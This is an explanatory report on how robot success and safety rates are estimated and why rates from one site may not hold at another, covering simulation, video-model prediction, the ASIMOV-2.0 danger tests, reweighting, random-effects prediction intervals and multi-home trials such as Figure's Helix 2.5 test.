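The first average covers N scenes run only in simulation. The second covers n scenes run both in simulation and in reality, and measures the simulator's error. For example, if the robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulation-only scenes, and in 40 of another 50 scenes in simulation but 35 of the same 50 in reality, the correction is −10 percentage points. The estimated real-world success rate is therefore 70%.

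The 50 real trials alone would also give 70%, so any benefit from adding the simulator is a smaller margin of error. The size of that margin depends on how often the simulated and real results differ for the same scene. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin from the real trials alone is about 13 percentage points. If the real robot fails in five scenes where the simulated one succeeds, and the results match in the other 45, adding the simulator reduces the margin to about nine points. If the results instead differ in 15 scenes, with only the simulated robot succeeding in ten and only the real one in five, there are still 40 simulated successes and 35 real ones, but the margin grows to about 15 points. In that case, the developer would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

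In practice, simulation has only modestly reduced the number of real trials needed. Badithela and colleagues tested two types of policy and needed 20–25% fewer real trials for similar bounds. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

The resulting bounds hold only for the range of scenes the developer drew the trials from. If all the paired trials take place in Kecskemét, the correction describes the simulator's error in Kecskemét. Córdoba has different bins and light, so both the robot's success rate and the simulator's error may differ there. The developer would need new paired trials in Córdoba to find out.

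### Predicting success from generated video

Building a simulated copy of a workplace takes time, but a learned video model needs only a starting image and a sequence of robot movements to generate a video of what would happen next. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues used such a model to predict the success rates of six policies from RoboArena, a shared platform for testing robots in the real world. For each policy, they gave the model the starting image and the policy's movements from each of the same 90 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged from the 540 generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded.

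The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The predicted ranking also nearly matched the real one.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful attempts, so earlier video models trained on them tend to generate successes even when the movements should lead to failure. A model that shows the gripper closing around a cup it would really have missed will overestimate success rates. Tu and colleagues therefore also trained their model on deliberately spoiled movements, such as a gripper that opens too early. They then tested how well the movements in the generated videos matched those the model was given. Their model's error was nearly the same for failed attempts (0.336) as for successful ones (0.328), while the error of OSCAR, the next-best model, rose from 0.445 for successes to 0.712 for failures.

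Even so, a correlation of 0.983 is weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on only six policies, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.998. The movements used for the predictions also appear to come from the real sessions. If so, they may have indicated the result, since a policy that drops a cup will often reach for it again. Predicting the outcome of attempts that no robot has made would be harder.

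Correlation also measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose six policies have real success rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and a model predicts 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but the prediction for the weakest policy is 30 percentage points too high.

A ranking is enough for some decisions, such as when a developer uses a video model to choose two of ten policy versions for real trials. A plant manager deciding how many people should stand by needs the success rate itself. The success rates of all six policies could fall by 30 points at a new plant without changing their order. A video model whose training data didn't include the plant's shiny brackets might predict none of that drop, and the error wouldn't show in the ranking.

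### Questions about danger

Safety suites mostly test a model's knowledge of danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's successor to an earlier ASIMOV suite.

The first part has 319 written scenarios based on reports from American hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options and rates its severity. It then reads a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, and judges whether the action would reduce the risk and how severe the likely injury would then be.

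The second part tests whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. It pairs 164 generated images with rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model must point to objects the robot can handle safely, and it fails if it points to one that breaks the rule.

The third part has 287 generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, based on the same kind of injury reports. The model has to detect whether someone is at risk, identify the likely injury, and find the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented it.

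ASIMOV-2.0 covers refusal only indirectly, through actions the model should judge harmful and objects it should leave alone. None of its scores measures whether a robot would ask a person for help when unsure.

The published scores are for the leading models of September 2025, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likely injury from text | 92.3% correct (average of three leading models) |
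| Recognizing whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct (same average) |
| Judging the effect of an action | 74% correct (top models) |
| Judging severity after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
| Timing an intervention to within half a second | 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Pointing to an object that breaks a rule | 38.6% to 75% of cases (range across models) |

The models were better at recognizing a danger in a written description than at judging what to do about it. They also did worse with video than with text, and GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower with video.

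None of these figures measures how often a robot behaves safely. The test question prompts the model to look for a danger, whereas a robot unloading a dishwasher has to notice a child without being prompted. The model that answers may also not be the one that moves the arm. In the Mercedes trial, one model tracked the workflow and another controlled the hands. Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the hospital reports to better represent rare injuries, so 92.3% is an average over a designed mix of scenarios and can't be converted into errors per hour of work.

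The timing score counts an answer as correct if it falls within half a second before or after the moment human raters chose. That moment was the last at which the robot could have prevented the injury, so an intervention half a second later would probably fail. The 56% may therefore include answers that would have come too late. All the models gave safer answers when they had more time to reason, but a robot may not have that time when a pan is tipping off a stove.

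The suite's designers reply that relying on real accidents would be worse. Accidents caused by AI-controlled robots are still rare, so there is little to learn from, and waiting for more would come "at a huge human cost". Nobody can ethically run 300 trials in which a real child might swallow a pill. The previous section's calculation for serious injuries supports this reply, because demonstrating a low rate from accident counts alone takes millions of robot-hours.

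The tests are better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If a model points to a box too heavy for its robot more than a third of the time, it is clearly not ready to decide what the robot should lift. Avoiding this mistake every time is necessary, but the developer still has to find out how the whole robot behaves with a real box.

Simulation lets researchers test dangerous behaviour without hurting anyone. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven navigation methods for a delivery robot on a simulated city sidewalk, with 100 popcorn deliveries each. The simulator recorded how hard the robot hit pedestrians and whether it spilled the food. The most successful method, CANVAS, delivered properly in 70% of runs. In 10% it spoiled the food, and in 20% it tipped over or collided so badly that a person would have had to rescue it. *CostNav* estimated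 the cost of its pedestrian injuries at $14.38 per run.

Another method, NavDP, had the lowest injury cost, at $9.30 per run, but it barely moved and ran out of time in 91% of its deliveries. In this suite too, a robot can look safer by doing less work, so the injury cost makes sense only alongside the delivery rate. The researchers also tested CANVAS on a real robot, and it met the delivery standard about as often as in simulation. That test didn't check the injury costs, which come from car-crash data adjusted for the robot's lower weight.

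## Why a rate from one site may not hold at another

A plant that runs thousands of careful trials on its own line can learn its success rate very precisely, and the rate at the next plant may still be much lower. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A site's success rate is the average of the robot's success rates under each condition that occurs there, weighted by how often the condition occurs.
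2. Sites differ in how often each condition occurs, in which conditions occur at all, and in how well the robot copes with a given condition.
3. A published rate is only the average, without the weights or the separate rates.
4. A reader therefore can't work out another site's rate from it, however many trials lie behind it.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and premise 3 is true of nearly every factory figure so far. People disagree about premise 2, particularly about how large the differences are.

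### Easy parts and hard parts

Suppose a robot picks loose brackets with 99% success and tangled ones with 70%. At a plant where 10% of the brackets are tangled, its overall rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%. At a plant where half are tangled, it is 84.5%. The robot handles each kind of bracket as well as before, but if it attempts 480 picks a shift, it fails about 74 times instead of 19. The same drop could happen at the first plant if a supplier started packing the bins more tightly and more brackets tangled.

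*Stow* (2025) reports results from 100,000 attempts by robots to put items into fabric storage bins in an e-commerce warehouse. The robots succeeded 90.7% of the time when they could place an item straight into free space, and 66.7% of the time when they first had to push the bin's contents aside. About four in five attempts needed no pushing, so the overall success rate was 85.9%. If half of the attempts had required pushing, the overall rate would have been 78.7%, even with the same success rate for each type of attempt. The share of attempts that dropped an item, damaged one or left some other problem to fix would have risen from 4.8% to 6.6%.

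The speed of storing items depends on which items arrive and how full the bins already are, so the researchers compared the robots only with people on the same floor. The robots stored 224 items an hour and the people 243.

### When reweighting works

The bracket calculation is an example of reweighting, which averages the old site's rates for each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs at the new site. It works if someone recorded the conditions at the old site, if the robot's rate under each condition is the same at both sites, and if the old tests included every condition that occurs at the new site. The manager in Córdoba would then only have to count tangled brackets for a day or two, which doesn't require a robot.

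The calculation can't give a single rate if the new site has a condition that nobody has tested. Suppose no brackets in Kecskemét were oily, but in Córdoba a fifth are oily, two fifths are loose and two fifths are tangled. The loose and tangled brackets contribute 67.6 percentage points to Córdoba's rate, and the oily ones could add anything from 0 to 20. The rate is therefore between 67.6% and 87.6%, and only trials with oily brackets can narrow that range.

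Reweighting also makes the overall rate less certain when conditions that were rare at the old site are common at the new one. If the 70% for tangled brackets came from 7 successes in 10 trials, its 95% interval runs from 40% to 89%. That puts the overall rate between 93% and 98% in Kecskemét, where a tenth of brackets are tangled, but between 69% and 94% in Córdoba, where half are.

The 78.7% calculated for the warehouse is likely to be too high. In a warehouse with fuller bins, even the bins that still had room would have less of it, so the easy placements would be tighter and would probably fail more often. A manager should reweight by how full the bins are, which affects the outcome directly, rather than by which movement the robot's software chose.

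Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out general rules for choosing the right variable. They call a result transportable if one can calculate it for a new population from experiments on the old population and mere observation of the new one. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then:

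effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

With a robot in place of the treatment and bracket types in place of ages, this is the calculation for Córdoba.

Suppose the researchers had recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't affect how the treatment works, but they correlate with age, which does affect it. If New Yorkers are no older but acquire the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unchanged result would be wrong. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion". A factory log that sorts brackets by supplier has the same problem. The supplier matters only because of how it packs the bins, and it may pack them differently for Argentina.

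Their last example concerns a variable that the treatment changes. A robot that takes the loose brackets first leaves the tangled ones to pile up at the bottom of the bin, so the robot partly determines the share of tangled brackets it encounters. A count of tangled brackets made in Córdoba while people still do the job would therefore give the wrong weights.

To keep track of such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim draw the causes of an outcome as a diagram of arrows and mark every quantity that might come about differently at the two sites. An unmarked quantity is assumed to work the same way at both. If only the mix of brackets is marked, reweighting is valid. If success itself is marked, perhaps because nobody recorded the light, the new site's rate can't be calculated from the old results alone and the site needs its own trials. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability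 of Experimental Results*, extends this method to arbitrary diagrams, where the task is to decide whether "commonalities override differences".

A plant manager needs knowledge of robots and factories to decide which marks to draw, and the theory doesn't supply it. People are also reluctant to commit to assumptions because, as Pearl and Bareinboim put it, "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". The causes below are all threats in their sense. A company that wants to apply its rate at another site would also have to state which of these causes it assumes to be the same at both sites.

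### What differs between sites

The most obvious difference between sites is the objects the robot handles. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a simulated UR5e arm with a suction gripper succeeded more than 80% of the time with objects under 0.6 kg and about 15% of the time with objects over 2.4 kg. For the Franka arm, weight mattered in combination with friction, and even light objects caused failures when they were slippery. A plant's success rate for light parts would not hold at a site with oilier ones, and if the plant had logged only weight, no one could tell why from the log.

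Lighting and layout affect what a robot sees and can reach. *RoboArena* (2025) describes reproducing the same lighting, camera angles and scenes at several institutions as "extremely challenging", and instead compares pairs of policies in whatever scene each laboratory has. In the altered LIBERO scenes, changing only the camera viewpoint lowered one policy's success rate by 31 percentage points.

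Calibration, or how closely the software's estimate of the arm's position matches its actual position, can vary even between robots of the same model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested one policy on two such robots, neither of which had supplied training data. The task was to charge a phone, which includes putting a plug into a socket. One robot succeeded in 43 of 60 trials and the other in 28. This is the largest of 54 such gaps in the paper's results, so luck may have widened it, but a slight difference in calibration would be a natural explanation because the task leaves so little room for error. In the warehouse, calibration errors were a main cause of failure in the easy placements.

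People nearby can lower a robot's success rate without touching anything. Suppose a robot needs 50 seconds for a cycle, must finish within 60 to succeed, and stops for 20 seconds whenever someone walks past. Six passers-by an hour would make six of about 70 cycles fail, or 9%. In a quiet corner, the same robot would complete nearly all of those cycles in time.

Network delay can lower a robot's success rate when the robot sends its camera images to a computer elsewhere. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) describes a supermarket robot that stocked 724 objects in 70 tasks, with more than 98% success per object and more than 87% per task. Sometimes several picks failed within one task, and the researchers believe the cause was network delay holding up the images. The same robot would presumably succeed less often in a shop with a worse connection. Running the policy on the robot itself would remove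 this cause of failure, and Parada presents Google DeepMind's on-device model partly as a solution for places without a reliable network.

Wear and software updates can make a rate out of date even at the site where it was measured. Gripper pads lose their grip over the months, so a rate from the first weeks may overstate later performance. A rate also applies only to the policy version that was tested, because updates usually improve performance but sometimes lower it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that, on a stool-assembly task, a policy trained with corrections from eight robots succeeded in 80% of trials, while a version trained with corrections from sixteen succeeded in 63%, and both test robots did worse with it.

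Companies also choose their first sites because the robot is likely to do well there. Mercedes-Benz's Joerg Burzer told WardsAuto that "it's important to choose the right tasks", and BMW Group is exploring which jobs at its Leipzig plant suit the humanoid AEON. Later sites will include places the company first passed over.

Finally, engineers adapt the site to the robot. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a pair of robot arms at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product. The team installed light panels to control the lighting and fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place. It also left out two steps people use, shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit, because the robots couldn't reproduce them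 reliably. The warehouse robots also had about two square metres of bright lamps shining on the bins. A rate from such a workstation applies to the robot together with its lamps and fixtures, so it may not hold for a buyer who omits them to save money.

### Staff and stop rules

All of these causes also affect intervention rates, because a robot that has problems more often needs more help. Intervention rates also depend on local staffing, since supervisors differ in how soon they step in and how many robots they watch.

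The effects of stop rules and foot traffic multiply. Suppose two plants use the same robot, but one sets it to stop when anyone comes within one metre and the other within two. If people walk past in straight lines, equally often at all distances, about twice as many will enter the wider zone. If the plant with the wider zone also has twice the foot traffic, it will log about four times as many protective stops per hour.

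A rule about when a robot should give up can improve one published figure and worsen another. In the warehouse, elastic bands hold the items in each bin, and the robot failed to clear them fully in 4.8% of attempts. It continued because 60% of those attempts still succeeded. However, they also accounted for 19% of the items that fell to the floor. If the operator told the robot to stop instead, the success rate would fall by about 2.9 percentage points, and people would have about a fifth fewer items to pick up.

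Intervention rates also depend on the kind of failure. A robot can try again if the item stays where it was, but an item on the floor may need a person to remove it, as *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out. Two warehouses with the same success rate could therefore have very different intervention rates if one handles more items that roll easily.

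When people take over from a robot, the success rate also depends on their skill. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a test in which six people operated robots by remote control to pack a phone into its box, with 20 trials each. The best operator succeeded 19 times and the worst 5 times. If a robot completed 90% of tasks alone and a remote operator attempted the rest with the same success rate as in that test, the combined success rate would be 99.5% with the best operator and 92.5% with the worst.

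### How widely sites might vary

No one can list every cause, so statisticians treat the differences that remain unexplained as random. The standard tool is a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials from different hospitals. Each site has its own true rate, drawn from a distribution of possible rates. For success rates, the model usually works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that no prediction can fall below 0% or rise above 100%:

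log-odds at site i = μ + uᵢ

Here μ is the log-odds at the median site, and uᵢ is site i's log-odds minus μ. The uᵢ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

Suppose the median site has a success rate of 96% (odds of 24 to 1, or log-odds of 3.18), and log-odds are normally distributed across sites with a standard deviation, τ, of 1. Then 95% of sites have log-odds within 1.96 of the median, between 1.22 and 5.14, which correspond to success rates of about 77% and 99.4%. About one site in six falls below 90%. The average over all sites is 94%, because bad sites fall further below the median than good ones can rise above it.

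The standard deviation of 1 between sites is only an illustration, but it shows how little a buyer elsewhere can learn from one site's confidence interval. If a robot succeeds in 4,800 of 5,000 trials at one plant, the confidence interval for its success rate there runs from 95.4% to 96.5%. Another 5,000 trials at that plant would narrow the interval but would not reduce the variation between sites. A buyer at a new plant needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the rate at a new site and accounts for that variation.

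A rate from one plant also doesn't show whether that plant is typical. If 96% is the rate at a randomly chosen site rather than the known median, the prediction interval for another site widens to between 60% and 99.7%, again with τ assumed to be 1. The problem is worse if the site was chosen for its good result. A company that tried five sites from the distribution above and published the best result would typically report about 98.7%, but the next site would typically reach 96%, with three times as many failures.

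In practice nobody knows τ, and companies would have to estimate it from the sites they have. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for this situation:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

The hats mark estimates, and SE is the standard error of μ̂. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites. It takes the place of 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty in τ̂, and it grows very quickly as k gets small. If the estimates are a median of 96% and a τ of 1, and each site has so many trials that its own rate is precise, the intervals are:

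| Number of sites | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% to 100% |
| 5 | 42% to 99.9% |
| 10 | 68% to 99.6% |
| 20 | 74% to 99.5% |

The formula gives no interval for two sites because they leave no degrees of freedom. Two rates are too few to estimate the between-site standard deviation, τ, well by any method. Even if both rates are exact, the true τ could plausibly be less than half the value estimated from them or more than thirty times as large. Separate rates from Kecskemét and Sindelfingen would be worth having, but they couldn't show how much a third plant might differ.

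Medical researchers also have trouble estimating how much results vary between studies when they have only a few. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* reports that more than half of the combined analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews include only two or three studies, and it calls estimating the variation from so few "difficult, if not impossible". It warns that an estimate of zero usually means the variation has gone undetected. It suggests assuming a moderate or large value and checking whether the conclusion still holds. A company with two or three pilot plants could do the same.

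Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated the published methods for calculating prediction intervals and found that the one from 2009 doesn't reach its nominal 95% coverage when there are few studies. Even a method that reaches 95% on average can produce a single interval that covers far more or far less than 95% of new cases. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t distribution an "ad hoc modification", and the normal distribution of site differences is also an assumption. The interval also applies only to sites that resemble the ones in the data, so one calculated from twenty car plants can't predict the rate in a kitchen.

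These weaknesses make the numbers rough, but a confidence interval from a single site is worse because it leaves out variation between sites altogether. Some medical reviewers do not publish one overall figure when sites vary too much. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, calculated ranges on the log-odds scale in much the same way and did not combine results when the range was wider than 10 percentage points. By that rule, a report should not give 96% as the overall figure for sites that range from 77% to 99.4%.

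The variation can also be small. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, trained a policy for picking up objects on recordings from 289 places and used it without further training on four types of robot. It succeeded in 70% to 83% of attempts, depending on the robot, and the arm with the shortest forward reach did worst. On the log-odds scale, the four rates have a standard deviation of about 0.35, part of which is noise from the limited number of trials. The team also sent the policy and its test procedure to three outside institutions, whose results broadly matched its own. This is good evidence that varied training data can make a policy less dependent on its site. But the task was simple, and in most of these tests a person marked the point where the robot should touch the object, which removed one source of error in unfamiliar scenes. All four rates were also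 well below what a production line needs.

### If every site gets its own tuning

Robot makers can reasonably reply that nobody takes a policy from Kecskemét and runs it unchanged in Córdoba. Engineers collect data at the new plant, train the policy further and test it until it works. Mercedes-Benz has described Apollo robots collecting data in a production environment to learn specific jobs, and the partners in the 2026 trial spent weeks on further training. In this view, the training procedure transfers to the new site and produces the 96% rate there too. Differences in brackets and light don't matter much if the robot is trained on them.

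The reply is right about how companies install robots, and it changes what they would have to measure. The useful figure would be the success rate a new site reaches after a stated amount of data and work. Google DeepMind has published something close to this for new robot bodies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) plots success rates against the average hours of data per task for two robots that the model first met during this final training, with the earlier version of the model for comparison:

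| Robot | Version 1, from least to most data | Version 2, from least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

Parada writes that adapting the new version to another two-armed robot takes a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The curves partly support this, because the new version gains much more from its data than the old one did. If that continues, tuning will take less effort and differences between sites will matter less.

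But the same procedure brought the SO101 to 53% and the Dexmate to 76%, so its results also vary. These percentages are consistent with as few as 15 trials per data point for the SO101 and 45 for the Dexmate. With that few trials, the 95% intervals would be 30% to 75% and 61% to 86%, and part of the gap could be due to chance.

Curves for new robot bodies also don't show how quickly a policy adapts to a new site. A new body has different arms, joints and sensors, but the room, objects and staff can stay the same, whereas a new plant usually changes the surroundings and keeps the body. A policy could learn a new arm quickly but be slow to learn to handle shiny brackets under a skylight. A curve for sites would plot the success rate at several new plants against the hours of data that engineers collected at each one.

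The Siemens team carried out the whole procedure at a new site. It developed its methods in a mock cell at a company laboratory, where it recorded about 900 demonstrations, then set up a similar cell in the factory and recorded another 2,535 in about two weeks. There it began with small, tidy piles of bags and made the task harder only after the policy had reached at least 70% success. The final success rates still "did not meet expectations". In each of the last two tests, the robots emptied a bin of 30 bags. The paper's breakdown of errors fits 13 failures per test, so the success rate was probably around 57%. Two weeks is a short time, and the team lists several improvements it would make. This one case can't show how often such projects fail, but it shows that a method refined in a laboratory can fall short on the factory floor even after tuning there.

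Tuning a policy to one robot can also make it work less well on others. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the basic policy for stool assembly succeeded in 76 of 120 trials on the two test robots. After further training with human corrections from a single other robot, it succeeded in only 2. With corrections from four robots, it succeeded in 96. The phone-charging policy followed the same pattern, though success on a simpler flower-arranging task did not fall. A policy with a high success rate after tuning to one robot or plant may therefore do badly elsewhere without new data.

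If the procedure is what transfers, each site is one trial of it. After a success at one site, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of sites where the procedure works is only 5%. The bound rises to 22% after successes at two out of two sites, and to 74% after ten out of ten. These bounds also assume that the sites were chosen at random, and no company chooses its sites that way.

The reply is weakest for safety. Each round of tuning produces a new policy, and a record of zero interventions in 1,000 shifts covers only the old one. The retrained policy might move faster past people or reach into a space that the old one avoided. Córdoba would have to start counting shifts from zero, though the old record would still be a reason for optimism. Parts of the system that tuning doesn't change, such as a force limit built into the arm, do carry over, as long as someone tests them with the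 new site's tools and loads.

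## What tests across many sites have found

The most direct way to learn how much a success rate varies between sites is to run one policy at many sites without retraining it. Few companies or laboratories have done this. Figure AI, whose older robot loaded parts at BMW, published one of the largest such tests in September 2026.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure tested humanoid robots on chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, "without any new training", according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026). The robots ran Helix 2.5, a model first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. The company's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%.

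*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) counts a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, put down the towels without arranging them, and rumpled the bedding.

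Figure ran the same test on a second policy, which had not learned from Index. The evaluation was blind, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Fold all four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
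| Making a bed | Place two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, and spread the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the policy without Index, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The gap between the policies is far too large to be chance. They had the same architecture and the same training data for the chores, so the difference comes from Index. But the weaker policy started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model started, as is more usual, from a model already trained on images and text. A policy that started that way would probably have beaten 8%. The test is good evidence that Index is better than no pretraining, but it doesn't establish that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining.

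The robot had its lowest success rate, 40%, on the chore with 14 toys, but it probably handled single objects best there. If each item succeeds or fails independently, that rate works out to about 94% per toy, compared with about 89% per towel for the chore with four towels, where its success rate was 62%.

The accounts of the test don't give the number of safety interventions. Anywhere from none to all of the 183 failures could have ended in one. The test was also too short to reveal much about rare injuries. Even if every trial had used its full time limit, the robots would have worked for only about 72 hours. If nobody was hurt in that time, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate, by the rule of three, would still be one per 24 hours of work.

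### What "unseen" covers

The test used unseen homes, toys, towels and bedding. Figure set the toys, towels and bedding aside beforehand and had an AI model and human reviewers check that they didn't appear in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in each home.

Figure trained a separate policy for each of the three chores, using data collected elsewhere, and then used the same version of each policy in all 30 homes. It didn't use the test results to choose the versions. The 56% is therefore an average over three specialised policies, and it doesn't predict how the robot would do at a fourth chore, such as loading a dishwasher.

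The overlap check covered the training data for the chores but not Index. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that users had uploaded more than 16 million videos by the time Figure launched Index under that name in August. Some of them may well show similar towels or toys. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the three test chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index; the similarity would be a problem if they made up most of it. Either way, what matters to a householder is that nobody has to collect data in the house first.

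### The comparison with Helix 02

Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would work. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a policy that controls the whole robot, from legs to fingers, using cameras and touch sensors. Figure compared its newer model, Helix 2.5, with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same task on data from its test site. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, according to 腾讯科技. It did so across 30 unfamiliar homes, while the Helix 02 policy had worked at a single site, according to 爱范儿.

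Neither account gives Helix 02's success rate or its number of trials. If the two rates are similar, Helix 02 must also have failed often, even at a site it had trained on. Much of Helix 2.5's failure rate may therefore come from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliar homes.

After the announcement, Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that a 44% failure rate proves that Figure's imitation-learning method cannot generalize. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that he defines generalization as working in a new place every time. He is right by that definition, but a robot that failed 44% of the time in its own training room would fail his test too. To measure how much unfamiliar homes lower the success rate, Figure would have to tune Helix 2.5 on data from some of the 30 homes and see how much its success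 rate rose there. Comparing Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 can't isolate this effect, because the two models also differ in their pretraining.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, made a simpler objection, that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Sunday's robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 points out that each of Sunday's trials was one garment, while each of Figure's was four towels. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62%. But garments and towels are different tasks, and the sites differed too. Zhao's general point holds anyway, because few people would leave a robot alone with the housework if it failed at nearly half of it.

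Figure expects more data to raise the rate. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight times as much Index data, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movements. The trend was regular enough that the errors of the three models trained on less data could be used to predict the error of the fourth to within 0.54% of the whole range. However, this error was measured on recorded movements and is not a success rate in a home. Figure compared success rates only with and without Index, and two points are too few to extrapolate to a rate of 80% or 90%.

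### What 14 trials per home can show

The 30 homes averaged 14 trials each. If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be 52% to 61%. Trials in one home share a bed, a floor and lighting, so they probably aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, the interval widens to about 49% to 63%. This is still fairly narrow and supports the claim that the robot can do these chores about half the time in homes like these.

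Fourteen trials in a home are too few to predict reliably how often the robot will succeed there. Eight successes in 14 trials would give a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 79%. Even if the robot were equally good in every home, chance alone would typically produce about four successes in the worst home and 11 or 12 in the best. Anyone who saw only those two homes would wrongly conclude that the sites differed greatly.

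爱范儿 reports that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. This doesn't show that the robot was reliable, because in a home where its true success rate was only 20%, it would still have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials. If the 30 homes were a random sample, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that the robot would succeed at least once in 14 trials in at least 90% of similar homes, but a buyer would expect a working robot to succeed more than once in 14 attempts.

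The press accounts give results by chore but not by home, although Figure must have the results for each home. Thirty homes are enough to separate real differences between homes from chance fairly well and to calculate a useful prediction interval for the next home. If the log-odds of success had a standard deviation of 0.5 between homes, about 95% of homes would have success rates between 33% and 78%. With a standard deviation of 1, the range would be 15% to 90%. Results for each of the 30 homes would show which range is closer to the truth.

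Such an interval would apply only to homes like the ones Figure chose and rented, which were all in one region. 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 similarly noted that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable in the gap of a sofa. Figure supplied the toys and bedding, and its staff made the mess. A family home in another country, with a toddler and a dog, would differ from all 30.

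The four hours of footage that Adcock posted from the homes also seems incomplete. In the part that 智东西 describes, folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so unless Figure sped up the footage, it must have left out many trials.

### Physical Intelligence's new homes

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, measured how being in an unfamiliar home affects the performance of its policy π0.5. The paper *π0.5* (2025) describes tests in three real homes that were not in the training data. Two-armed robots on wheeled bases put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. They attempted each task ten times in each home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%.

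The paper charts these scores for each home, which is more detail than most companies publish, and concludes that the robot succeeded consistently in all three. But three homes are too few to estimate how much results might differ in a fourth, and the scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates.

The more informative test took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The researchers trained versions of the policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data constant so that only its variety changed. Scores in the unfamiliar mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well as a control policy trained on data from the test rooms themselves, so being in unfamiliar rooms lowered its scores little, if at all.

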